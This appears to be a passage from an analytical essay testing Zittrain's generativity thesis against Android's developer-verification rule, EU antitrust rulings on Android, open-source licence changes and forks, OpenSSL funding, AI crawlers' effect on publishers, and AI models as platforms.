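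Google offered a more useful figure when it introduced an earlier measure with the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. Google looked at major families of fraud malware that abuse permission to read one-time passwords or spy on the screen, and found that over 95% of installations came from internet sideloading. This is good evidence about where such malware comes from, but it does not show how many sideloaded apps are fraudulent, and it cannot show whether checking developers' identities would stop the fraud.

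Forsythe also cites an estimate that scams cost consumers $442 billion in a year. That figure includes all scams, many of which don't involve installing an app.

Google uses its other main figure to argue that the rule inconveniences hardly anyone. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that by November 2026 developers had registered millions of apps, which accounted for "over 99%" of Android installs. The figure counts installations, so one popular messaging app can outweigh thousands of obscure programs. Most of those installs also come from Google Play, where Google registered eligible apps automatically.

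Google's June post, also called *Android developer verification* (2026), reported coverage of nearly all installs on Google Play but only "a large majority" of those from elsewhere. In 2019 about 13% of the installs that Kotzias and colleagues studied came from outside Google Play. If that share still held and all the unregistered installs came from outside the store, 1% of all installs would be about 8% of those from outside it. The 99% figure also does not show how many developers have not registered, or why. Zittrain would worry most about these developers, because a new kind of program starts with very few users.

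### Independent measurements

Kotzias and colleagues studied 12 million Android devices from June to September 2019, using records from a security company's customers. The records usually showed which program had installed each app, so the researchers could compare sources. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, a definition that covers intrusive advertising software as well as malware. Over the four months, 18.3% of the devices encountered an unwanted app.

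The table shows some of their results. The last column is a rough calculation from the two share columns, with Google Play set to 1.

| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of its app files that were unwanted | Risk per install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Package installers, mostly manual installs | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 19 |
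| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 19 |
| Browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% | Too few to calculate |

Sideloading is riskier, as Google says, but how much riskier depends on the measure. Apps that people installed by hand were four times as likely to be unwanted as apps from Google Play if we count distinct app files, and about 19 times as likely if we count installations. Neither figure contradicts Google's figures of 50 or 90 times, since Google may have counted only serious malware and its data are more recent. But because the ratio varies so much with the measure, it is hard to use without knowing how it was calculated.

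Most unwanted installs still came from Google Play, because people get most of their apps there. Necro, the most common malware in the study, reached 680,000 devices. It had been found inside CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play. CamScanner's developers blamed an advertising component from another company. Verifying the developers would not have kept the malware out of the app.

The figures for phone makers and carriers also weaken Google's argument. Their software often came with the phone and installed other companies' apps, and these installs were about as risky as manual ones. Samsung and the phone carriers are well-known companies, so anonymity was not the main problem there. Some rival stores were also much safer than others. Only 0.7% of the app files from Amazon's store were unwanted, compared with 11.7% from Huawei's. This suggests that a store's own checks matter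 a lot, whether or not Google runs it.

Other results support Google's case. Kotzias and colleagues found that 86% of signing keys had signed no unwanted apps and 13% had signed only unwanted apps. Blocking a developer could therefore stop many unwanted apps at once. Some of this split is automatic, since a key that has signed only one app must fall into one group or the other. They also found that 1.8 million devices had apps signed with a test key whose private half has been published. Anyone can use that key, so it does not help identify an app's author.

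But the study is seven years old, so it cannot show how common banking malware is now. Its data came from people who used one company's security software, and devices in China, where Google Play is restricted, were underrepresented.

More recent evidence comes from Singapore, one of the first four countries, where scams that police class as "malware-enabled" were declining well before Google's rule took effect. In 2023 victims reported 1,899 cases and lost S$34.1 million, according to ZDNET's *Singapore struggles with scams as cybercrime cases keep climbing* (2024). Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* shows that cases fell notably in 2024, although losses rose to S$129.1 million. One victim lost about S$125 million of that, according to Daily Excelsior's *Singapore lost SGD 1.1 billion to scams in 2024* (2025), so everyone else lost about S$4 million. Losses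 fell sharply in 2025, according to Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. By the first half of 2026 these scams were not among the ten most common kinds, the tenth of which had 353 cases.

The police credited the fall in cases in 2024 largely to several measures by the government, banks, phone companies and others. Google's earlier measure may have helped. It blocks apps that are downloaded from a browser, messaging app or file manager and ask for a permission that fraudsters often abuse. This is narrower than developer verification, because the app's author can remain anonymous and many harmless apps never ask for those permissions. Google's *Launching enhanced fraud protection pilot in India* reports that the pilot in Singapore blocked nearly 900,000 high-risk installations. Google (2026) later reported 266 million blocked attempts in 2025, across 185 markets.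 These totals count attempts to install apps that "may" commit fraud, so they could include legitimate apps and repeated attempts by the same person.

Malware scams have not disappeared. In June 2026, Singapore Police Force's *Police advisory on malware enabled scams on Android devices targeting senior citizens* (2026) warned of new cases involving TikTok advertisements. Victims had lost more than US$53,000 in under three months, according to Asia News Network's *Singapore Android users lose over US$53,000 in less than 3 months*. Scams of all kinds cost people in Singapore far more, S$410.6 million in the first half of the year, according to Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). In 80.8% of cases, the victims transferred the money themselves. Some investment scammers sent people to fake investment apps in official app stores.

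Singapore tightened identity checks for SIM card registration, but scammers kept getting cards through shell companies and through people who registered for them. The police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related phone lines in 2025, over twice as many as the year before. Criminals could obtain developer accounts in the same ways. Verification would still take them time and money, but it would not keep them all out.

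The rule will probably stop some fraud, especially by careless or repeat offenders. The 24-hour wait seems well suited to stopping scams that depend on panic. In Singapore the benefit is likely to be small, because other measures came first and most scams do not need malware. It could be larger in countries where banking malware is more common.

### The opponents' case

F-Droid objected soon after the announcement. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux said the rule would create a "choke point". F-Droid distributes programs by many independent developers and cannot make them register with Google. It could register the apps' names itself, but said this would "seize exclusive distribution rights" to other people's work. It predicted that the rule would end the project.

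F-Droid also argued that it already had a better safeguard, according to heise online's *F-Droid*. It said that it ensures each app matches its published source code, which anyone can inspect, so the author's real identity is irrelevant. The argument is strong for apps whose code people actually read, but the safeguard does not help someone who has downloaded a fake bank app from a link in a message.

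F-Droid made its prediction before Google announced the bypass. Google has since published a guide to registering apps from open-source collections. F-Droid can probably survive, but once the rule covers all sources, its users will need the bypass for every app whose author has not registered.

In February 2026 more than 30 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Tor Project and the Free Software Foundation, signed an open letter to Google. They objected that it was extending its "gatekeeping authority beyond its own marketplace", according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google to reverse* (2026). CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google's planned mandatory developer registration for Android* reports that they asked Google to drop mandatory developer registration for apps outside its store and work with developers on other security improvements.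 Software Freedom Conservancy added in *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) that collecting developers' legal names could put them in danger.

A campaign, Keep Android Open, tells users that their phone "is about to stop being yours". It raises three main objections:

- **Anonymity.** Malware authors can register, while dissidents and people writing privacy tools may not dare to. Google answers that they can use a limited account or rely on people who have turned on the bypass. But 50 devices are not many for a tool meant to help people get around censorship. A government that wanted to stop an app like ICEBlock could also ask Google who had written it.
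- **Barriers for hobbyists.** A volunteer who gives away a small program has to pay, sign a contract and show ID to reach the public normally. Google says that registering an app takes less than ten minutes. That may be true for someone with the right documents, but a volunteer gets little in return for even a small effort.
- **A single point of control.** Google runs the register, and the bypass depends on Google Play Services, which it can update without a new version of Android. It could therefore make the bypass harder or remove it.

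The campaign exaggerates when it says the rule will cover every device with "no opt-out", because the bypass exists and uncertified devices are exempt. It also says on its page that the bypass has not shipped, which is no longer true. But it is right that a tedious installation can deter much of an app's audience. Epic found this with its store on European iPhones, where there was no 24-hour wait.

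Google announced the rule while it was fighting the court order in Epic's case, and EFF said that registration could give Google a new way to protect its app store monopoly. Google would also learn what developers outside its store were making and how they distributed it. There is no evidence so far that Google has used the register this way, but it could misuse the register later even if it created it for honest reasons.

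### What this means for Zittrain's claims

The evidence partly supports Zittrain's claim that security drives closure. Google was responding to real fraud, and the wait and restart it requires fit the way scammers work. Under the rule, Google charges a registration fee but no commission, whereas Apple charges a commission on payment links. Frey quotes support from Brazil's banking federation and from ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, none of which has an obvious interest in Google's store revenue. But the rule is much broader than the threat, since it requires ID even from the developer of a calculator app.

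His claim that users demand lock-down has less support. Google says users asked for more transparency and feel safer with verified developers, but its explanation includes no numbers. In an Android Authority reader poll, 79% of more than 7,300 respondents said the rules hurt Android's openness or were overkill. These were enthusiasts who chose to answer, so they do not represent ordinary owners. The public support Google cites comes from banks, governments and a developers' group. Phone owners did not get to choose between two versions of Android.

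Zittrain was right that a company can keep changing a tethered device after selling it. Google can add the check to phones that people bought years ago because it delivers the change through its own services. People who chose Android because it was open did not agree to this when they bought their phones. But none of the cases so far involves a government using the new register to block an app, and it is too early to measure any effect on innovation.

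Android is not fully locked down. Google checks apps' authors but does not review what the apps do, and determined owners can still install anything. Google added the bypass after hearing from experienced users, which gives some support to the prediction by Thierer and others that customers would resist. Still, Zittrain's term "contingently generative" fits well, because both the ordinary route and the bypass now depend on Google.

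### How to tell whether fraud falls

The staggered rollout gives researchers a good way to test the rule, by comparing countries where it already covers direct downloads with similar countries where it does not. Suppose malware scams fall from 10 to 6 per million phones in one country after the change, and from 10 to 7 in another where the change has not yet happened. The estimated effect of the rule would then be a reduction of about one scam per million phones, not four.

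Researchers can use the last months of 2026 to check the method. Verification does not yet cover direct downloads in that period, so if fraud from such downloads suddenly falls in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand, something else is probably reducing it.

Police and banks would need to record whether a harmful app was involved, where the victim got it, and whether its developer had registered. They should report numbers of cases as well as losses, because one huge theft can hide a general improvement, as it did in Singapore in 2024. They should also track total scam losses among Android users, since criminals who can no longer install malware may instead persuade people to transfer the money themselves.

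Only Google has some of the other information. It could publish how many people start the bypass and how many give up, and have independent researchers examine a sample of the apps it blocks to see how many are harmful. It could also report how often registered developers distribute malware and how quickly banned ones return with another identity. These numbers would help European regulators decide whether the rule meets the Digital Markets Act's test of strict necessity. It would be most useful to compare the rule with the narrower block on apps that request sensitive permissions. If that block already stops nearly all the fraud, there is little reason to make every developer show ID.

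## Platforms built on shared open infrastructure

Many platforms depend on shared open infrastructure, meaning protocols, open-source software, public web pages and similar resources that many platforms use and no single platform owns. Apple built the Mac's operating system partly from free software, Amazon rents out databases that other people wrote, and AI companies train their models on public web pages. A firm that builds on such a resource can end up controlling what other people do with it. Google, for example, can add an identity check for app developers to nearly every Android phone outside China, even though anyone may copy and change Android's source code. A firm can also take so much from a resource that the people who maintain it stop sharing.

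### Infrastructure and platforms

Email shows the difference between infrastructure and a platform. Its public protocols are infrastructure. Anyone can run a mail server that follows them, and its users can write to people on other servers. Gmail follows those protocols too, but it is also a platform, because Google decides which outside programs may read a Gmail user's messages, and on what terms.

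In *Infrastructure studies meet platform studies in the age of Google and Facebook* (2018), Plantin, Lagoze and colleagues argued that platforms are becoming more like infrastructure, while companies are reorganising existing infrastructure to work like platforms. For example, a small shop that takes all its orders through Facebook depends on Facebook about as much as on its phone line, but Facebook can change its terms at any time.

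Tilson, Lyytinen and Sørensen, in *Research commentary-digital infrastructures* (2010), urged other researchers to study digital infrastructure through two "paradoxes". They explained both again in a paper about phones, *Change and Control Paradoxes in Mobile Infrastructure Innovation* (Tilson, Sørensen and Lyytinen, 2012). The paradox of change is that infrastructure must be stable enough for newcomers to connect to it, yet flexible enough to keep growing. The paradox of control is that firms want the inventions that come from letting many people contribute, but also want to steer those inventions to their own advantage. Firms therefore compete for "control points", the parts of a system that others cannot avoid using.

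"Paradox" may be too strong a word for what is mostly a trade-off. The 2012 paper tested the idea on only two cases, iOS and Android, and the model fits both partly because it allows almost any outcome. But the concept of a control point is useful because it describes how a system can be open in nearly every part and still have one part that everybody needs and one company owns.

### How a firm controls what it does not own

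IBM lost control of its own PC. West (2003) recounts in *How open is open enough?* that IBM rushed into personal computers in 1980 with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers soon sold copies that ran the same programs. Buyers needed compatible software but not the IBM brand, so control passed to Microsoft and Intel. IBM tried unsuccessfully to regain it over the next decade, spending billions of dollars.

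A firm can also gain control over a platform built on open infrastructure that nobody owns. It first adopts the open base, which saves years of work and reassures partners who would not want to depend on a competitor's private system. It then adds its own layer, which users need and competitors are not allowed to copy. Once people rely on that layer, the firm can offer it to partners on conditions that restrict what they do with the open base.

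Apple took the first two of these steps with Mac OS X, in a strategy that West calls "opening parts". It published the lowest layers of the system and kept the ones that made a Mac different from other computers. Programmers could run the free part, Darwin, by itself, but it would not run ordinary Mac programs. (TiVo's recorder, with Linux inside a locked box, was a cruder version of the same thing.)

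When a firm publishes code, it permanently gives up the chance to profit from it, so firms mostly open the layers on which they no longer expect to compete. Sun Microsystems tried another compromise, which West calls "partly open". Customers could see the code, but the licence made it hard for competitors to use. West thought most users gave firms little credit for partial openness, and several software companies later found the same.

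### Android's code and Google's contracts

Google, which bought Android's original developer in 2005, publishes Android's source code under a licence that lets anyone make a fork, or independent version, and sell it without paying. The published code runs a phone's basic functions but does not include Gmail, Google Maps or the Play Store, which a manufacturer needs a contract with Google to install. Google also supplies functions such as push notifications through its closed services, so some apps that work on an ordinary Android phone fail on a fork.

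In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android contracts. The Commission reported in its announcement, *Antitrust* (2018), that manufacturers considered the Play Store a "must-have", partly because users could not lawfully download it themselves. More than 90% of apps downloaded on Android devices outside China came from the store. The Commission objected to three of Google's conditions, and the EU's courts later upheld its objections to two of them.

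| Type of condition | What Google required | Did the courts uphold the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling | Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser too | Yes |
| Anti-fragmentation | Manufacturers that wanted Google's apps could not sell any device running a fork Google had not approved | Yes |
| Revenue sharing | Manufacturers and phone networks got a share of advertising revenue if they installed no competing search service on an agreed range of devices | No |

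The bundling mattered because people tend to use whatever is already on a phone. In 2016, Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices but less than 25% on Windows phones, which did not come with the Google search app. Any greater preference for Microsoft's products among Windows phone buyers can hardly explain such a wide gap.

The anti-fragmentation condition had the most influence on which versions of Android could succeed. It barred manufacturers that preinstalled Google's apps on any of their devices from selling even one device with an unapproved fork. The Commission found evidence that this had stopped several large manufacturers from making devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork. A fork needs manufacturers to reach many users, and few developers will adapt their apps to a fork with few users. Google could therefore keep competing versions small while leaving the code open.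 In *Commission's Android decision is win for consumer choice and innovation* (2018), the European consumer group BEUC called the result "a highly controlled ecosystem".

SCL's *Google Fine for Android Dominance Actions* quotes Google's reply that Android had "created more choice for everyone, not less". The technology trade association CCIA said in *European Commission Issues Problematic Antitrust Decision Against Android* that the anti-fragmentation agreements kept the system stable. This argument has some merit. Tilson and colleagues noted that fragmentation had caused trouble for Symbian, and a developer who has to test an app on ten incompatible systems may not bother with most of them.

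The Commission answered that Google could have set technical standards for the devices that carried its own apps, without controlling what else a manufacturer sold. It also said that Google had produced no credible evidence that forks would malfunction or fail to run apps. The first point seems decisive, because a Fire OS phone that ran apps badly would not have made the same manufacturer's ordinary Android phones any less reliable.

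In September 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the Commission's finding on revenue sharing and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again and lost on July 2, 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) held that the anti-fragmentation agreements were liable to limit the market for incompatible versions of Android and so strengthen Google's dominance. Google has no further appeal within the EU, as The Next Web's *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* (2026) notes. The Court also held that the Commission did not have to establish what would have happened without the contracts, so the judgment does not estimate how many forks would have succeeded.

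Probably few manufacturers would have sold phones running Android forks even if Google had not banned makers of phones with its apps from doing so. Google lifted the ban in its European contracts in late 2018, and forks remained rare on European phones. The apps missing from forks seem to have been a bigger obstacle than the ban.

In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese manufacturer Huawei on a trade blacklist. Fortune (2019) reported that Huawei could go on using Android's open code but would lose Gmail, Google Maps and the Play Store. Huawei released its own system, HarmonyOS, whose early versions used Android code. In under five years it became the second most used phone system in China, according to Fortune (2024). Phones in China did not normally come with the Play Store, so buyers there gave up little. Outside China, where buyers expected Google's apps, Huawei's phone sales collapsed.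 The loss of Google's apps may not explain the whole difference, because the United States also cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips, and some Chinese buyers probably wanted to support a national company. Still, Huawei succeeded with Android's open code only where buyers could manage without Google's apps.

Google has also reduced outsiders' access to new code. It used to develop some parts of Android in public, including the Bluetooth software, but in 2025 it moved all the work to a private branch, according to Winaero. From 2026 it publishes new source code twice a year instead of four. Google said this would simplify development and make the code more stable and secure, and it still releases security fixes every month, as Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026) reports. Independent versions such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS rely on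 the published code (Heise's *Android*, 2026), so they may wait longer for new features. Google could make these changes without altering Android's licence, which lets people use the code Google has published but sets no deadline for publishing the rest.

### When cloud companies sold other firms' software

Google kept its most valuable layer to itself, but three smaller companies, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, gave away their main products, and bigger companies began to sell them. Elastic's Elasticsearch searches large collections of data, HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers from written descriptions, and Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so other programs can fetch it quickly.

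Each company hoped to earn money from services around its free software, such as running it for customers. But the licences also let Amazon and other cloud companies run the same software for their customers. If hosting one customer's database costs $6 a month, and the company that writes the software needs another $4 per customer to pay its programmers, it has to charge at least $10. A cloud company that doesn't help develop the software can charge $7 and still make a profit.

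In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) writes that investors then tend to press the software company for better returns, and it adopts a licence less favourable to the cloud companies. Its users and contributors may respond by starting a fork from the last open version. Foster counted about 18 projects that had moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018. A company can change the licence this way only if it controls the project and has the necessary legal rights, which it may get by having contributors sign over their copyright.

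The new licences still let people read the code, and most customers could keep using it. Elastic and Redis offered a licence that required anyone selling the software as a service to publish the code for the whole service, which no large cloud company wanted to do. HashiCorp's licence barred competing products.

| Project | New licence | Fork | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 2021 | OpenSearch, started by Amazon | Elastic added an open-source licence in August 2024 |
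| Terraform | 2023 | OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation | IBM bought HashiCorp in 2025 |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, under the Linux Foundation | Redis added an open-source licence in 2025 |

The companies had a real grievance, but they had also received a lot for free. Willison (2024) noted in *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing* that more than 700 people had contributed to the software over fifteen years. Redis was restricting their work as well as its own employees'. By contrast, employees had written almost all of Elasticsearch and Terraform.

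Redis's contributors organised their fork, Valkey, in less than a week, according to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which supports the project. Visser's *Community Erosion Post License Change* (2025) found that nine of Redis's 24 contributors stopped contributing after the fork, while Valkey grew from 18 contributors to 49 in eighteen months. In 2025 Valkey averaged 80 proposed changes a month, compared with 42 for Redis. Visser's analysis appeared on the website of Percona, which sells support for open-source databases and has a commercial interest in the dispute. The contributor figures also depend heavily on who is counted, since The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* put Valkey's total at over 700.

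It is unclear whether the restrictions worked for the companies that imposed them. Foster cites a study by an analyst at RedMonk, a research firm, that found no evidence of an effect on their financial results. Redis says the change "achieved our goal" because Amazon and Google now maintain their own fork, Valkey, though it admits that the change damaged its relationship with its community. Redis's claim makes some sense, even if it sounds like an excuse. The company had complained that the cloud companies took its software without investing in it, and they now pay programmers to work on Valkey.

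Openness survived these disputes fairly well. Nobody can withdraw an open licence from copies already in circulation, so the forks could start with complete, working programs. Foster found that contributors to the forks came from a wider range of organisations than contributors to the originals, especially when a neutral foundation was in charge. The forks are also unlikely to change their licences, because no single company can decide to do so. Foster measured participation mainly by counting changes to the code, which misses planning and support, but the projects clearly differ in who controls them.

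Amazon, Google and Oracle supported these projects, but others may not have similar backing. Foster found only five lasting forks, all of which came from the licence changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. In most of the other cases, users seem to have either accepted the new terms or switched to other software.

### Who pays for upkeep

Some components are so useful that every large company relies on them, but none feels responsible for them. One example is OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed.

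The flaw was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, state a length of 64,000 bytes, and receive that byte followed by almost 64,000 bytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords or the site's secret encryption key. The mistake had been in the released software for two years. The internet monitoring company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

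When Heartbleed was discovered, OpenSSL had one full-time programmer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned some money from contracts, but those paid for features that particular customers wanted, and hardly anyone paid for a general review of the code. Afterward, more than a dozen technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, pledged nearly $4 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. Each company pledged about $100,000 a year, which it could easily have afforded before.

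Each company had a reason to wait for another to pay for repairs, since they would help its competitors just as much. Software doesn't wear out or run out as more people use it, but its maintainers have limited time. A component can therefore look healthy because it gains users every year, while one overworked programmer answers all the bug reports.

AI tools have added to maintainers' workload. Dash (2026), in *Endgame for the Open Web*, writes that automated coding agents flood open-source projects with contributions that only look legitimate, and that dozens of the most popular projects have limited or stopped contributions from newcomers as a result. Dash, a technologist and writer, does not list the projects, but curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, is a clear example of the pressure. In January 2026 its maintainer ended rewards for security reports because worthless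 AI-written reports were taking up too much time. Closing a project to newcomers also does long-term harm, because unpaid contributions are one way new programmers learn and build a reputation.

### AI companies and public web pages

Websites and search engines long had an informal bargain. A search engine could copy a site's pages using a crawler, a program that reads web pages automatically, and the search engine sent readers to the site. A site could ask crawlers to stay out by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, but for years the main search engines respected it.

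AI companies also use crawlers, both to gather training material and to look up answers. When a chatbot gives a full answer, people have less reason to visit the page it drew on. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for a large share of the world's sites, compared the number of pages each company's crawlers requested with the number of visitors that company sent. The table gives the ratios for July 2025. The last column is a rough calculation for a hypothetical site that earns one cent from each visitor and spends a thousandth of a cent serving each page to a crawler.

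| Company | Pages crawled per visitor sent | Site's gain or loss per visitor, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 | +0.995 |
| OpenAI | About 1,100 | −0.1 |
| Anthropic | About 38,000 | −37 |

At these costs, a crawler is worth admitting if it reads fewer than 1,000 pages for each visitor it sends. The ratios are unstable, and Anthropic's had been about 287,000 in January of the same year. They also somewhat overstate the imbalance, because visits from a phone app often don't show where the visitor came from. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it benefits when publishers are worried. But even if the true number of visitors were ten times as high, Anthropic's crawler would have cost this imaginary site more than it brought in.

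The calculation leaves out people who would have visited the site if a machine had not answered their question first. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time and on a link inside the summary 1% of the time. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of searches without a summary. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of question asked, since Google shows summaries more often for questions that have a short answer. Wikipedia's human page views fell by about 8% in a year, according to an October 2025 post by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it. The foundation also reported that automated programs accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic but only 35% of page views, because they request obscure pages that it does not keep ready to serve.

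Dash gives more alarming figures. He writes that AI companies hit some sites half a million times for every visitor they send, and that traffic to technology publications has fallen by over 50%, and by over 90% at some. He does not explain where these numbers come from. Half a million is well above any of Cloudflare's ratios, and publishers have also lost readers because of changes to search rankings and social networks. Dash is right about the direction, but the measured losses so far are smaller than he claims.

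Publishers responded by shutting crawlers out. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined robots.txt files and terms of use on 14,000 websites. In the year to April 2024, sites closed off over 28% of the text in the best-maintained sources of one widely used collection. In mid-2025, the crawler-payment company TollBit found that about 13% of requests from AI crawlers ignored robots.txt, so Dash goes too far, at least for that period, in calling the file "effectively dead" because AI companies ignore it. The share of requests that ignored it had been rising fast, though, and a site that wants to block those crawlers needs passwords, paywalls or a company like Cloudflare.

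Such barriers also keep out researchers and others who have done nothing wrong. Some publishers now block the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that stores old copies of web pages. Dash points out that the archive has sometimes held the only accurate record of material that officials removed.

In July 2025, Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers and introduced "pay per crawl", which lets a site charge a crawler for each page. In *Abundance vs. Scarcity*, Keller (2026), policy director of the think tank Open Future, sees this as an attempt to make information scarce again so that people can sell it. He fears that big publishers will negotiate good deals while small ones, libraries and researchers lose out. The scheme also resembles what Google did with Android, because Cloudflare runs a service that many websites need and could set the terms on which machines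 may read them, even though it does not own the web.

Keller would rather keep pages open and tax AI companies when they sell their services. The money would go to the people and institutions that produce public information, and to AI systems that serve the public. Many European countries already charge a similar levy on blank discs and copying devices to compensate copyright holders. The hard part would be deciding who gets the money, since the contributors range from newspapers to people who post on forums. Keller concedes that his plan is "a distant possibility at best".

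Keller also acknowledges that supporters of openness have already moved towards charging for access. Creative Commons, whose licences encourage sharing, has cautiously engaged with a pay-per-crawl standard. Open Future has proposed that museums and archives charge AI companies for bulk access to collections, even when the works are out of copyright. Keller defends these as reluctant measures to keep institutions running. That may be so, but a researcher with no budget would face the same charge unless the institution made an exception.

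A single publisher has little power over AI companies. If a newspaper blocks a company's crawler, the company's chatbot can often answer from another site that covered the same story, and the newspaper loses the few visitors the chatbot was sending it. AI companies need somebody to keep reporting the news, but they don't depend much on any one publisher. Keller and Dash both conclude that publishers and volunteers have to act together.

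### Could AI give control back to users?

Mike Masnick is more hopeful in Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web*. He learned to make websites in the 1990s by looking at the code of pages he liked and changing it. He thinks amateurs gave up making websites because pages became too complicated to copy and adjust, and because social networks offered an easier way to reach people.

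He argues that coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs from a description, have removed the technical barrier. On a Saturday he mostly spent building a fence, an agent made him a video-conferencing system that he later used for staff meetings. He replaced a commercial writing tool in the same way, and now has the agent change whatever annoys him.

Masnick also argues for open protocols. His task manager checks his feed on Bluesky, a social network built on a public protocol, and lists each morning what needs his attention. The protocol allows this, whereas a company running a contingently generative service could cut off his program the next day. He thinks that without open protocols, people using AI tools would be building things on services that someone else controls, and that without AI tools, open protocols would remain a hobby for programmers.

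Masnick can be criticized for exchanging one set of powerful companies for another, and he accepts that using OpenAI to escape from Meta would be "just switching landlords". He answers that people can increasingly run good models on their own computers, as he already does for some tasks.

In Zittrain's terms, coding agents greatly improve ease of mastery, one of the five factors in generativity. Their effect on transferability is less clear. Masnick responds to worries about buggy AI-written code by saying that he makes tools only for himself, so little can go wrong. But VisiCalc changed business because millions of other people could run it, and a program made for one person does not spread that way. That may not matter if everyone can describe what they want and get their own version.

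His argument does not really answer Keller and Dash, because it is about who can build things, and they are worried about who will maintain the materials. A coding agent is trained on public code and explanations, and the programs it writes usually depend on free components such as OpenSSL. If the people who produce and maintain these stop, Masnick's tools will get worse too. Dash has read the article and agrees that communities might build "good AI" of their own, but he doubts that the largest companies' systems will do the job.

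### A different route to lock-down

Zittrain's account, in which bad code drives users towards closed devices, explains little of what happened to Android's forks, the web, or the software of Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. Google stopped manufacturers from selling devices running Fire OS without phone buyers asking it to. The three software companies restricted their licences for financial reasons, and a crawler can ruin a website's finances without containing harmful code.

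On the web and in the licence disputes, openness suffered because some parties took a great deal from a shared resource and returned too little for its producers to go on sharing. The producers then closed it, whereas in Zittrain's account the pressure to close comes from users. Android does not fit this pattern. Google pays for most of Android's development and gives the code away, so it is hardly a free rider. It used a closed layer to protect its income from search, which is the explanation competition lawyers would have given.

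In both routes to lock-down, success attracts people who exploit the openness, and the system has no good way to tell them from anyone else. The anonymity that helped spammers now helps crawlers that pretend to be ordinary readers. Open-source maintainers who turn away newcomers because of worthless AI-written contributions are very close to Zittrain's story, since the problem is strangers' contributions, but they are mostly short of time rather than afraid.

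One-sided use needs different remedies from those Zittrain proposed. His two-mode PC would not help a newspaper that has lost its readers, and better virus scanners would not have paid for a second programmer at OpenSSL. Money might help if it reaches the people who do the work. Valkey's example suggests that a shared resource can stay open when its largest users need that particular resource and pay to maintain it. AI companies have less reason to pay to maintain any single website, so the web is probably in more danger than the databases. Researchers could test this by following similar sites, some paid by AI companies and some not, and recording which are still open to everyone after a few years.

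## AI models and agents as open or controlled platforms

Mike Masnick made his own tools with a coding agent that runs on an AI model. Many commercial products, including tutoring apps, legal research services and customer-support bots, also depend on models that their makers did not build. The makers of these products are complementors, and the model is their platform.

An AI model can be hosted or open-weight. A hosted model stays on its owner's computers, and outside programs send it requests through an API. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

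### Hosted and downloadable models

The table applies Zittrain's five factors to both kinds of model. The ratings are based on his definitions but are not his own.

| Factor | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Very high, since the strongest models are hosted | High, but usually some months behind |
| Adaptability | Developers can add instructions and data, within the owner's rules | Developers can also retrain the model or remove its safeguards |
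| Ease of mastery | High, since plain English is often enough | The same if another company hosts it, but running a large model oneself takes expertise |
| Accessibility | Open to anyone the owner accepts as a customer | Anyone can download it, but the largest models need very expensive hardware |
| Transferability | An app spreads easily but stops working if the owner cuts it off | People can pass on modified copies, subject to the licence |

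Hosted models are contingently generative, meaning that people can build on them but the provider can change the models or withdraw access. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and it brought one of them back, for paying users, only after many users protested. Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut off most of the access that the coding-tool maker Windsurf had to Claude models, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Zittrain proposed his API neutrality rule to prevent this sort of exclusion, but mainly for companies that dominate their market, which Anthropic did not.

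Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model in this way, but few people can run the biggest ones at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of nearly 90 PCs with 32 gigabytes each. Most users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company, though they can change hosts if they dislike the terms. Moving between models can also be easy. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tested Kimi with a tool that works with any service that copies the format of OpenAI's API. Moonshot was charging half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

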